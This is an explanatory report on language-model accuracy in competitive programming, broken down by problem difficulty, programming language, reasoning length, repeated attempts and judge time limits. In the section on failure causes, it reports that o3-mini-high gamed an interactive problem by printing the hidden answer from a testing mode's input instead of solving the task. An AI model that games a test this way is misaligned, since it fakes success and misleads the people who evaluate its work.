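| | Expert's editorial | 96.2% | 92.9% | 62.1% |

From the easiest third of problems to the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 54 percentage points without help and by 34 points with the expert's editorial. Not knowing the method therefore accounts for about 20 points of the drop, though this estimate is rough because the hardest third had only 29 problems.

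Giving the average model a problem's editorial, which explains how to solve it, raised accuracy by more than 18 percentage points on the easiest third of problems. Accuracy on the hardest third doubled, but only to 16.5%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 33 points to 43. Weaker models often couldn't turn a correct explanation of a hard problem into a working program.

Models still fail some problems when given an expert's editorial, which Hadhoud and colleagues call an implementation gap. This term may overstate the role of coding, because the experts wrote for readers who already knew the standard contest techniques. A model that fails with such an editorial may have been unable to fill in a step the expert left out, which is a failure of reasoning.

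Using their own editorials barely changed the models' average accuracy over all problems, which went from 23.2% to 23.1%, but some individual models changed a lot. DeepSeek R1 rose from 28.9% to 45.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 41.0% to 31.3%. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a flawed editorial can make a model stick to a bad plan. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* offers the same explanation for GPT-4o's lower score with the planning prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o was least accurate on greedy problems, where a program makes the choice that looks best at each step. It is easy to write a false argument that such a rule works.

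An expert also checked 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 for a single contest. Only one misunderstood the problem in a way that mattered. The expert judged 15 of the methods correct, and 12 of these led to accepted programs. Of the other three programs, two were too slow and one crashed. None of the seven incorrect methods led to an accepted program, so most of these two models' failures began with the method. When weaker models wrote programs from stronger models' editorials, they did at least as well as with their own in every pairing, and often much better.

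Program length may still explain part of the fall, because a longer program has more places to make a mistake. In the collection Dou and colleagues used, the reference solutions averaged 10.3 lines at the introductory level, 27.4 at the interview level and 33.7 at the competition level. Suppose a model gets each line right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. GPT-4's 72% on introductory problems would then mean that *p*^10.3 = 0.72, so *p* is about 0.97. The same *p* gives a predicted accuracy of 42% on interview problems and 34% on competition problems. GPT-4 scored 46.5% and 36%.

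The fit is good, but it doesn't prove that errors build up line by line, since problems with long solutions also tend to need harder ideas. The calculation fails for a problem like "Colouring Game", whose solution is very short but hard to find.

### Why most failed programs give wrong answers

"Wrong answer" is the most common verdict on failed programs, mainly because a program built on a mistaken idea usually still compiles and runs, but prints the wrong output. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, it accounted for 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 80 of Claude's 115. The paper's small public tests exaggerate these shares because slow programs can finish them in time. But Hadhoud and colleagues used complete test sets and still found that wrong answers were the largest group of failures.

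The way judges record failures adds to the count of wrong answers. Hadhoud and colleagues recorded each program's first failure, so a program that is both wrong and slow counts as wrong if a small test comes before a large one. Time limits mattered more for some of the stronger models, especially the Claude models. These often had a workable method but missed the step that would have made it fast enough.

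*LiveCodeBench Pro* compared errors in 125 rejected programs by o3-mini with those in 125 by human contestants of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in implementing it. This is compatible with the implementation gap that Hadhoud and colleagues describe, because a model can make fewer coding mistakes than people of the same rating and still make enough to fail many hard problems.

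A few failures have odder causes. On an interactive problem, where the program had to work out a hidden answer by sending queries to the judge, o3-mini-high wrote a program that printed the hidden answer if it was in the input and a fixed guess otherwise. The program relied on a special testing mode in which contest sites include the answer in the input, which they don't do in the contest itself.

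### What longer reasoning and more attempts add

Longer reasoning helps most on problems slightly too hard for a model to solve without it. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 16 times as much text per problem as the closely related DeepSeek V3. V3 solved 12.7% of the easy problems and none of the medium ones, while R1 solved 56.3% of the easy problems and 9.9% of the medium ones. Turning on reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 16.9% to 36.6% on easy problems but left it at 1.4% on medium ones. None of these models solved any hard problems, with or without reasoning.

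The gains also varied by topic. R1's rating in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements, was nearly 1,400 points higher than V3's. In game theory, R1's gain was among its smallest, and Claude did slightly worse with reasoning than without. These results are compatible with the harm that the planning prompt did to GPT-4o, because R1 learned to reason at length during training and used more than 16,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o had to fit a plan, a proof and a program into 2,048 tokens.

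Repeated attempts had a similar effect. The rating of o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten, but it still solved no problems in the hard tier. A model rated 2334 has only about a 1% chance of solving a problem rated 3100, according to the rating formula. Game theory, greedy problems and problems that need careful casework were among the five topics that gained most. In these topics a model can often guess a rule without proving it, so more attempts give it a better chance of guessing correctly.

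OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini when it could make several attempts and also run code. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes most of the remaining difference of about 400 points to running code. A model that can run code can write a slow program that is certain to be right, then compare its output with the fast program's on thousands of small inputs to find where they disagree. It can also print the answers for small cases and look for a pattern, which is how a person might discover the repeating table in "Colouring Game".

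By 2026, repeated attempts combined with feedback greatly improved results even on olympiad problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems. When Ficek and colleagues tested the same model with only one answer per problem, it earned 37.2% of the IOI points and solved 42.0% of the ICPC problems.

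GenCorrect, the paper's own method, runs for up to five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits 10 that differ from one another. Their scores go into the prompt for the next round. On the 2025 IOI problems, the paper's larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, averaged 304 points with single answers. With GenCorrect it averaged 343.9 after one round and 502.0 after five, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

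The gain was smaller on the 2025 ICPC problems. The same model solved about seven of the 12 with single answers, 9.0 on average after one round and 9.6 after two. Three more rounds added nothing. Ficek and colleagues think the difference comes from the feedback. The IOI gives points for solving parts of a problem, so the score shows which parts of a program already work. The ICPC judge only accepts or rejects the whole program, so a rejection on a hard problem gives very little information about what to change.

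## How accuracy differs between languages on the same problems

Comparing a model's Python score with its Rust score is fair only if both come from the same problems. Two 2026 benchmarks meet this condition. Multi-LCB, by Ivanova and colleagues, covers twelve languages, and PROBE, by Nogueira and colleagues, covers five. In both, most models do about as well in Java as in Python. The drop from Python to Rust varies much more between models. One loses less than a percentage point, and another loses more than 60.

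### One set of tests for twelve languages

Multi-LCB uses problems from LiveCodeBench and converts the LeetCode ones so that programs read input and print their answers. A converted table starts with its number of rows, and each row follows on its own line, so `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` becomes the three lines `2`, `1 2` and `3 4`. LiveCodeBench had already left out problems with more than one valid answer, so the judge only has to compare the printed text with the expected text.

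Earlier multi-language benchmarks translated the test code into each language. MultiPL-E, a version of HumanEval in other languages, needs a translator of about 500 lines for each language, according to *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025). An error in one translator could lower the scores in that language alone.

To check the conversion, Ivanova and colleagues compared 17 of their Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores. They found an average difference of 3.6 percentage points and concluded that the conversion adds no difficulty in Python. But 16 of the 17 scores were lower than the published ones, by up to 8.6 points, so something in the new setup may lower scores slightly. The other eleven languages have no published scores to compare with, so the conversion could not be checked this way for them.

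### Scores by language

The main comparison uses problems released between February and May 2025, to reduce the chance that a model saw them in training. Every score for ten attempts is a multiple of 1/131, which suggests there were 131 problems. The 24 sets of scores all come from openly available models and include two sets each for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, at low and medium reasoning effort.

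The average pass@1 was 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, and just under 29% in Scala. The other eight languages averaged between 33% and 39%. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Python | Java | C++ | Rust | Scala | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 70.4% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
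| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning on) | 46.3% | 36.7% | 39.7% | 20.5% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 36.6% | 35.3% | 31.1% | 34.3% | 20.2% | 31.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 16.8% |

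Four models account for most of Python's lead over Java. The lead is 3.7 percentage points across all 24 sets of scores, but it falls to 0.9 points without two Nemotron models from NVIDIA and two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own R1. In eight of the 24 sets, the Java score was higher than the Python score. For a typical model in this group, the choice between Python and Java makes little difference to accuracy.

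The gap between two models can be much larger in Rust than in Python. GPT-OSS-120B scores 7 points higher than OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B in Python, but 68 points higher in Rust. The order of two models can also reverse. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 3 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B in Python, but 23 points lower in Rust and 21 points lower in Ruby. Qwen3-8B scores 10 points higher than Qwen3-Coder-30B in Python, but 14 points lower in Rust. Someone who picks a model for Rust by its Python score could easily pick the wrong one.

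A weak model can score fairly evenly across languages. Seed-Coder-8B scored between 20% and 27% in all twelve, and its Python score was slightly below its average. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only 4 points lower in Scala than in Python. Other models had more trouble with Scala, some of which may come from the old compiler version in the test setup.

### What ten attempts change

Most of the differences in GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy between languages disappear when it gets ten attempts at each problem. With one attempt (pass@1), its scores range from 54.1% in Scala to 72.3% in C++. With ten (pass@10), they range from 84.0% in Scala, PHP and C# to 88.6% in Ruby, a gap of six problems out of 131.

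With exactly ten programs per problem, pass@10 is the share of problems the model solved at least once. Dividing pass@1 by pass@10 therefore gives the share of programs for those problems that were correct, assuming both scores come from the same ten runs.

| Model and language | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Correct programs out of ten, on problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, C++ | 72.3% | 86.3% | 8.4 |
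| GPT-OSS-120B, Python | 71.1% | 87.0% | 8.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Scala | 54.1% | 84.0% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Rust | 47.7% | 82.4% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Ruby | 49.4% | 71.8% | 6.9 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, Python | 64.4% | 84.0% | 7.7 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, Java | 40.8% | 74.1% | 5.5 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, Rust | 2.8% | 18.3% | 1.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B can solve nearly as many of these problems in Scala as in C++, but it is less reliable in Scala. It fails 1.7 times as often in Scala as in C++ when given one attempt, and 1.2 times as often when given ten. The gap between the scores was bound to narrow somewhat with more attempts, because no score can exceed 100%, but the relative gap in failures narrows too.

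A model can have about the same pass@1 in two languages for different reasons. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores just under 50% in both Rust and Ruby. With ten attempts per problem, it solves 82.4% of the problems in Rust, close to its 87.0% in Python, so its weakness in Rust is mostly unreliability. In Ruby it solves only 71.8%, so there are at least about 20 problems that it solved in Python but never in Ruby. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's weakness in Java is also mostly unreliability, but in Rust it failed all ten attempts on more than 80% of the problems.

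GPT-OSS-120B is therefore about as useful in Scala as in Python for a user who has good tests and can discard the programs that fail them. But a user who takes the first answer gets a wrong program 46% of the time in Scala and 29% in Python.

### How the programs fail

PROBE helps explain where these mistakes come from, because Nogueira and colleagues recorded the verdicts for six models in Python, Java, C++, C and Rust. The table shows three of the models. "Tests passed" is the average share of a problem's tests that a program passed, so it is higher than pass@1.

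| Model | Result | Python | Java | C++ | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Tests passed | 70% | 69% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| | Did not compile | 0% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Tests passed | 44% | 43% | 42% | 39% | 34% |
| | Did not compile | 0% | 7% | 11% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Tests passed | 38% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| | Did not compile | 1% | 18% | 26% | 25% | 42% |

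Accuracy in Python and Java is again almost the same. On average across all six models, programs passed 48% of the tests in Python, 47% in Java, 46% in C++, 43% in C and 39% in Rust. The stronger models' scores differ little between the five languages. GPT-4.1-mini scores 3 points lower in Rust than in Python, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 2 points lower. Qwen2.5 14B scores 14 points lower, and 42% of its Rust programs don't compile.

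In Multi-LCB, wrong answers were the most common failure for every model in almost every language. That includes Python, so wrong answers alone don't explain why other languages score lower. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to additional errors: missing imports and mismatched types in compiled languages, and crashes while reading input in Java, C# and Go. Timeouts were also more common in Java, Rust and Go. Empty answers and trivial syntax errors were rare and came mostly from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

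These errors are only the immediate causes. A model that omits an import in Rust but not in Python is presumably worse at Rust, and the obvious explanation is that its training data contained less Rust.

### The amount of training code

Most public code is written in a few languages. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, 10 of 619 languages make up more than 90% of the code. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, that tutorials and question-and-answer sites favour the same languages.

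The amount of code in each language explains why models struggle with rare languages, but not how the common ones rank. Python comes first in Multi-LCB, and the average JavaScript score is about 12 points lower. Yet JavaScript makes up 17.0% of The Stack v2, Java 8.4%, C++ 5.4% and Python only 3.6%.

On self-contained problems, most of the models in Multi-LCB and PROBE score within a few points of their Python results when they write C++. Jiang and colleagues write that models' abilities "degrade precipitously" in languages that include C and C++, but these results don't support that for C++.

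Two models in PROBE allow a better test of the effect of training on code. Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B are the same size and from the same family, but the second specialises in code. Its test pass rate is 6 percentage points higher in Python and 10 points higher in Rust, and 29% of its Rust programs don't compile, compared with 42% for the general model. Additional training on code seems to help most in languages where the general model was weakest.

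### Strict compilers

Rust's compiler rejects many programs that would run in Python. Here is the flagstone problem, Theatre Square, in Rust:

```rust
use std::io;

fn main() {
    let mut s = String::new();
    io::stdin().read_line(&mut s).unwrap();
    let v: Vec<u64> = s.split_whitespace()
        .map(|x| x.parse().unwrap())
        .collect();
    let (n, m, a) = (v[0], v[1], v[2]);
    println!("{}", ((n + a - 1) / a) * ((m + a - 1) / a));
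}
```

Rust lets a program change a variable only if it is declared with `mut`, so writing `let s` instead of `let mut s` causes a compile error if the program later changes `s`. Rust also gives every list a single owner. If `v` holds a list, then after `let w = v;` the list belongs to `w`, and the compiler rejects any later use of `v`. In Python, both names would refer to the same list.

To estimate how much this strictness lowers accuracy, we can look at only the programs that compiled. For Qwen2.5 14B, 58% of the Rust programs compiled, and they passed 24/58, or 41%, of their tests. The same calculation for Python gives 38%. Rust's deficit seems to disappear, but the comparison is biased in Rust's favor because programs for easy problems compile more often. Across the five languages, this model's compile errors rose from 13% on the easiest level of problems to 39% on the hardest.

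Nogueira and colleagues also showed each model its error and allowed two revisions, which gives a fairer comparison. In Rust, compile errors fell by 8 points and the share of tests passed rose by 7. Python improved by 4 points, because models could also correct crashes and slow programs. The average gap between the two languages therefore shrank from about 8 points to about 5. Part of Rust's deficit came from compile errors that models could fix once they saw the message, but more than half of the deficit remained after both revisions.

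Compile errors were even more common in *Beyond Pass Rate*, which tested nine small open models on LeetCode problems in twelve languages. They made up 63% of failures and were the most frequent verdict for every model, though their share was smaller for the stronger models. PROBE shows the same pattern, and only 6% of the Rust programs written by its strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, fail to compile. A strict compiler lowers accuracy a lot only when the model is weak in the language. Java's compiler also checks every type, yet most models score about as well in Java as in Python.

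### Reading the input

In the read-and-print form, turning the input into numbers takes one line in Python and six in the Rust program above. In some languages, it also requires knowledge unrelated to algorithms. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that R, a language for statistics, has three ways to run a program and three sets of functions for input and output, but only one method of reading the input that works everywhere. They had to specify this method in their prompts for R.

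In Multi-LCB, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, so a model that can solve a problem in TypeScript should know enough to solve it in JavaScript. The gap is hard to explain except by input handling or the test setup. Ten attempts raised the JavaScript score only to 14.5%, so the model probably made the same mistake repeatedly.

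The evidence that input handling hurts Java is weaker. Ivanova and colleagues found far more runtime errors in Java than in Python, but five of the six models in PROBE, which also uses the read-and-print form, had fewer. PROBE's prompts describe the input format in a separate section for every problem, while Multi-LCB's converted LeetCode problems rely more on examples, which may leave more room for mistakes. If so, describing the input more clearly could remove some of the differences between languages.

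### Fine-tuning on Python alone

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Many of the programming examples are in Python. OpenCodeReasoning, for instance, contains about 600,000 problems with Python solutions. This could explain why accuracy is highest in Python even though public code contains more JavaScript, Java and C++.

The models with the largest gaps in Multi-LCB fit this explanation. Ivanova and colleagues describe OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B as not explicitly trained in multiple languages. The second scored 56.0% in Python, 33.1% in Java and 1.1% in Rust.

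Training of this kind may even make a model worse at other languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is the same size as the Nemotron models but doesn't write out long reasoning, scored 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B more than doubled that Python score but scored only 2.8% in Rust. The 14-billion-parameter models show a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 22.0% in Python and 16.7% in Rust, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 41.8% and 3.7%.

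These pairs don't show the same model before and after training, so other differences between the models could contribute. But better reasoning alone should help in every language, since the method for solving a problem is the same. The reasoning models' much worse results in Rust suggest that they learned to reason about problems and to write Python as a single skill.

Some of the skill in Python carried over to similar languages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 39.4% in Python and 40.1% in Ruby, which resembles Python in its loose typing and short programs, but only 7.0% in Scala. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model, has no such gaps and scores above 54% in all twelve languages, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model's accuracy uneven across languages.

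### Training models in rare languages

If a lack of training causes the low scores, more training in a language should raise them, but the results depend on the kind of training. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeating the existing code in rare languages more often during a model's initial training brought only small gains. Fine-tuning a finished model on the same code had almost no effect. These experiments reused code that the models had mostly seen already, so they don't show what a larger supply of new code would do.

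Agnostics, a method from Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The researchers started with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and 5,369 Codeforces problems. For each problem, the model wrote 32 programs in the language it was learning. Each program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it didn't.

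The training algorithm then compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 32 programs pass. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each passing program has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failing one about −0.4. The model becomes more likely to write programs like the four that passed. If all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

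This was a serious obstacle in Fortran, where the untrained model produced only 158 correct programs in about 170,000 attempts. To get the training started, the team had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, read some of the faulty programs and write advice on using Fortran correctly. They added this advice to the training prompts but left it out of the final test. They did the same for OCaml.

The final test used 499 LiveCodeBench problems that already asked for programs that read input and print output. The scores are pass@1, and each language had its own separately trained model.

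| Language | Qwen3 4B before | Qwen3 4B after | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% | 9% | 25% |
| R | 10% | 15% | 9% | 19% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% | 0% | 17% |

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 4 in Fortran, 15% to 6%. It had no correct Fortran programs to copy and learned only from its own attempts and whether they were correct, so it must already have known enough Fortran to write a correct program occasionally. Part of what looks like missing knowledge of a rare language is therefore knowledge the model can't yet use reliably.

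Because all the practice problems came from programming contests, the models may have become better at contest problems in general, but changes in their mistakes suggest that they learned the language too. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because these errors are easier to see in a program that is otherwise sound. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 classified the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

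Training on a stronger model's solutions worked less well. The team trained Qwen3 4B on 1,987 Fortran solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote with reasoning turned on, and Qwen's score rose only from 0% to 3%. Claude itself scored 12%, and Qwen saw far fewer programs than it would have written during practice, so a larger set of solutions from a better model might help more.

Two smaller models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve with practice, perhaps because the Codeforces problems were too hard for them. With much easier problems, Qwen3 4B improved by 4 points in Lua and 5 in Julia but lost a point in R.

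The starting scores also suggest that accuracy depends on more than the amount of public code. Lua makes up 0.53% of The Stack v2 and Julia 0.10%, but Qwen3 4B scored almost the same in both. Fortran, at 0.07%, has nearly as much code as Julia, but the model scored zero in it.

### Newer models in Python, Java, Rust and Elixir

Multi-LCB leaves out the commercial models that many people use. A practitioner writing on HackerNoon tested four of them and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a commercial model made for programming, on 100 LeetCode problems published between October 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 15 were easy, 59 medium and 26 hard. Each model answered in Python, Java, Rust and the much less common Elixir, and LeetCode's judge ran the programs.

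| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 94% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 84% | 93% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 82% | 77% | 39% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 73% | 65% | 65% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no reasoning) | 50% | 52% | 51% | 35% |
| Average | 76% | 77% | 70% | 50% |

Accuracy was again similar in Python and Java. Three models did better in Java, one did better in Python, and one had the same score in both. The problems used LeetCode's function format, so the models did not have to read input. The similarity therefore doesn't depend on the read-and-print format that Multi-LCB and PROBE use.

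The author applied a threshold of about 12 points to all five models and concluded that none of the differences between Python and Rust were statistically significant. But the threshold depends on the scores. For GPT-5 mini, the author's formula gives about 9.5 points, and the model scored 13 points lower in Rust than in Python. With so many comparisons, that difference could still be due to chance, but the test doesn't rule out a real weakness in Rust. In Elixir, four of the five models scored between 15 and 43 points lower than in Python, which is far too large a difference to attribute to chance.

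The same models also answered 321 LeetCode database problems in two versions of the query language SQL. All five scored 10 to 19 points lower in Oracle SQL than in MySQL, although the two versions are mostly interchangeable. LeetCode users have published about 15 times as many solutions in MySQL as in Oracle SQL. Many of these problems are old enough that solutions could have been in the models' training data, so memorization may account for some of the difference.

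Accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of public code in a language. By the author's count, GitHub has 26.5 million public projects in Python, 20.2 million in Java, 1 million in Rust and 120,000 in Elixir. Rust has about one twenty-sixth as many projects as Python, and its average score is 6 points lower. Elixir has about one eighth as many as Rust, and its average score is 20 points lower than Rust's. Beyond a certain amount, more public code in a language may do little to improve accuracy.

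The gap between languages may be shrinking. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 20 problems that Li and Krishnamachari gave it in Elixir. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model in the LeetCode test, solved 83 of 100 in Elixir, one fewer than in Python. Its training data may include a few of the problems, because it came out in December 2025, after some of them were published, and its training cutoff is unknown. But only 0.05% of the solutions published on LeetCode are in Elixir, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of its score.

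## How language and difficulty act together

Across many models, average scores are slightly higher in Python than in C++ on the same problems. On difficult contest problems the order often reverses, and some leading models score more than 10 percentage points higher in C++. One reason is that a Python program usually runs much more slowly than a C++ program using the same method, and harder problems more often need methods with many steps.

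### When a correct program is too slow

Suppose a problem gives a list of 20,000 numbers and asks how many pairs of them have some property. Checking every pair takes 20,000 × 19,999 / 2 comparisons, or about 200 million basic steps. The time this takes depends on the machine and on what each step involves, so the table assumes round figures for the speed of each language.

| Language | Assumed steps per second | Time for 200 million steps | Steps possible in 2 seconds | Steps possible in 4 seconds |
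|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 500 million | 0.4 seconds | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Java | 250 million | 0.8 seconds | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Standard Python | 20 million | 10 seconds | 40 million | 80 million |

With a 2-second time limit, the same correct algorithm passes in C++ and Java but runs out of time in Python. Python is slower largely because its interpreter checks the type of every value at each step, while a C++ compiler determines types before the program runs.

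At these speeds, the choice between C++ and Python matters only for methods that need between 40 million and 1 billion steps. Both programs finish in time if the method needs fewer steps, and both fail if it needs more. Many easy problems need fewer than 40 million. With 1,000 numbers instead of 20,000, checking every pair takes about 500,000 steps, which Python completes in 0.025 seconds. Problem setters often choose large inputs for harder problems to rule out simple, slow methods, and then even the intended method can take tens of millions of steps. But some hard problems, such as "Colouring Game", need very little computing.

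Knowing Python better helps a model on problems of every difficulty, but Python's slowness hurts its score mainly on hard ones. Suppose a model writes correct programs for 90% of easy problems in Python and 87% in C++, and for 40% of hard problems in Python and 38% in C++. If a quarter of its correct Python programs for hard problems are too slow, its Python score on those problems drops to 30%. Python is then 3 points ahead of C++ on easy problems and 8 points behind on hard ones, although the model still knows Python slightly better.

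### How judges set time limits

The simplest rule is to give every language the same time limit. Multi-LCB (Ivanova et al.) does this, allowing 6 seconds per test in all twelve languages. The Python program in the example would still fail because it needs 10 seconds.

Some test setups give slower languages extra time. If the limit in the example is 2 seconds for C++ and 4 seconds for the other languages, Java can carry out 1 billion steps, as many as C++, but Python only 80 million. Doubling the limit therefore removes Java's disadvantage but leaves most of Python's. Another remedy is PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter that translates frequently repeated code into machine instructions while the program runs.

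A judge can also base time limits on human-written programs. For PROBE, Nogueira and colleagues timed correct human solutions in each language and allowed three times as long as the slowest one took on its longest test. With up to 250 solutions per problem and language, the slowest can be very slow, so these limits are loose and mainly stop endless loops and extremely inefficient programs. PROBE also includes only problems with at least three correct human solutions in Python, which probably excludes some that are too demanding for Python.

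Equal time limits show whether a program would pass in a contest that treats all languages alike, while time limits based on human solutions show whether the program is reasonably fast for its language.

### Contest problems in C++, Python and Java

The Chinese company StepFun describes a test called CF-Div2-Stepfun in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its report on the language model of that name. The test has 53 problems from Codeforces Division 2 contests, which are for contestants rated up to 2100. Eight models each wrote eight answers to every problem in each of three languages. StepFun used the standard Python interpreter instead of PyPy and doubled the time limits for Python and Java.

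| Model | C++ | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash | 86.1% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 83.5% | 74.1% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.6% | 66.5% | 80.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.1% | 63.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.2% | 68.4% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2-Thinking | 67.9% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 59.0% | 46.4% | 58.0% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 46.9% | 43.6% | 39.6% |
| Average | 71.4% | 63.0% | 66.9% |

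All eight models did best in C++. DeepSeek V3.2's scores follow the pattern of the worked example, with Java less than a point behind C++ and Python 15 points behind, or about eight of the 53 problems. Python's speed can't be the only cause of that gap, because Step 3.5 Flash scored 81.5% in Python under the same limits. Most of these problems therefore have a Python solution that is fast enough, and DeepSeek V3.2 must have failed to find or write some of them.

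The Java scores also depend on more than speed. Step 3.5 Flash ranks first in C++ and Python but third in Java, behind Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Those two models' Java scores were within 2 points of their C++ scores, so the Java time limits were probably long enough, and Step 3.5 Flash is probably weaker at writing Java. Kimi K2-Thinking and MiMo-V2 Flash also scored lower in Java than in Python.

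StepFun wrote its own tests, including large random inputs and cases based on mistakes in failed human submissions. When it checked the tests on real submissions, they accepted every correct one but caught only 92.45% of the incorrect ones, which is 49 out of 53 if there was one incorrect submission per problem. All the scores may therefore be slightly too high.

In *CodeElo*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) submitted models' programs to Codeforces. They used 387 problems from 54 contests, allowed up to eight attempts at each, and turned the results into ratings comparable with those of human contestants. They ran several models in both C++ and Python, and every one had a higher rating in C++.

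When the prompt named no language, nearly all models chose Python more than 95% of the time, and they did worse than when the prompt required C++. People mostly chose C++, which accounted for 201 of the 250 human submissions that Quan and colleagues picked at random. Users who let the model choose the language for a contest problem may therefore get a less accurate answer.

Quan and colleagues attribute the C++ advantage to the language's speed, but models may also have seen more good contest solutions in C++ than in Python, since people write most of them in C++. Apart from o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview, every model in their main test solved fewer than 1% of the problems rated 1300 or higher, so those models' ratings depended mostly on easier problems, where speed matters less often.

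### Which models gain from C++

On OJBench, a set of 232 olympiad and university contest problems, the effect of switching to C++ varied widely. Wang and colleagues tested 37 models in both languages, with eight answers per problem. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Pass@1, Python | Pass@1, C++ | Pass@8, Python | Pass@8, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.3% | 46.1% | 48.7% | 61.2% |
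| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 44.3% | 48.7% | 56.5% |
| o1 | 26.5% | 33.2% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0% | 26.0% | 37.1% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning on) | 18.3% | 14.7% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.9% | 1.0% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| OlympicCoder-7B | 8.8% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues write that most reasoning models do better in C++ than in Python, but only 9 of 20 have higher C++ scores in their own pass@1 results. Only five gained more than a point, all from OpenAI or Google. These five include the four models with the highest Python scores.

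Most of o4-mini's gain from Python to C++ came from medium and hard problems. Its overall score rose by the equivalent of about 30 problems. It had already solved about 30 of the 36 easy problems in Python, so easy problems could add at most about six, and medium and hard problems must account for at least 24 or so.

Extra attempts didn't close the gap between Python and C++ either. With eight answers per problem, o4-mini solved 113 problems at least once in Python and 142 in C++. GPT-OSS-120B's weakness in Scala, by contrast, mostly disappeared with ten attempts. Trying again can fix an occasional careless mistake, but it doesn't help when the model's method is too slow in Python.

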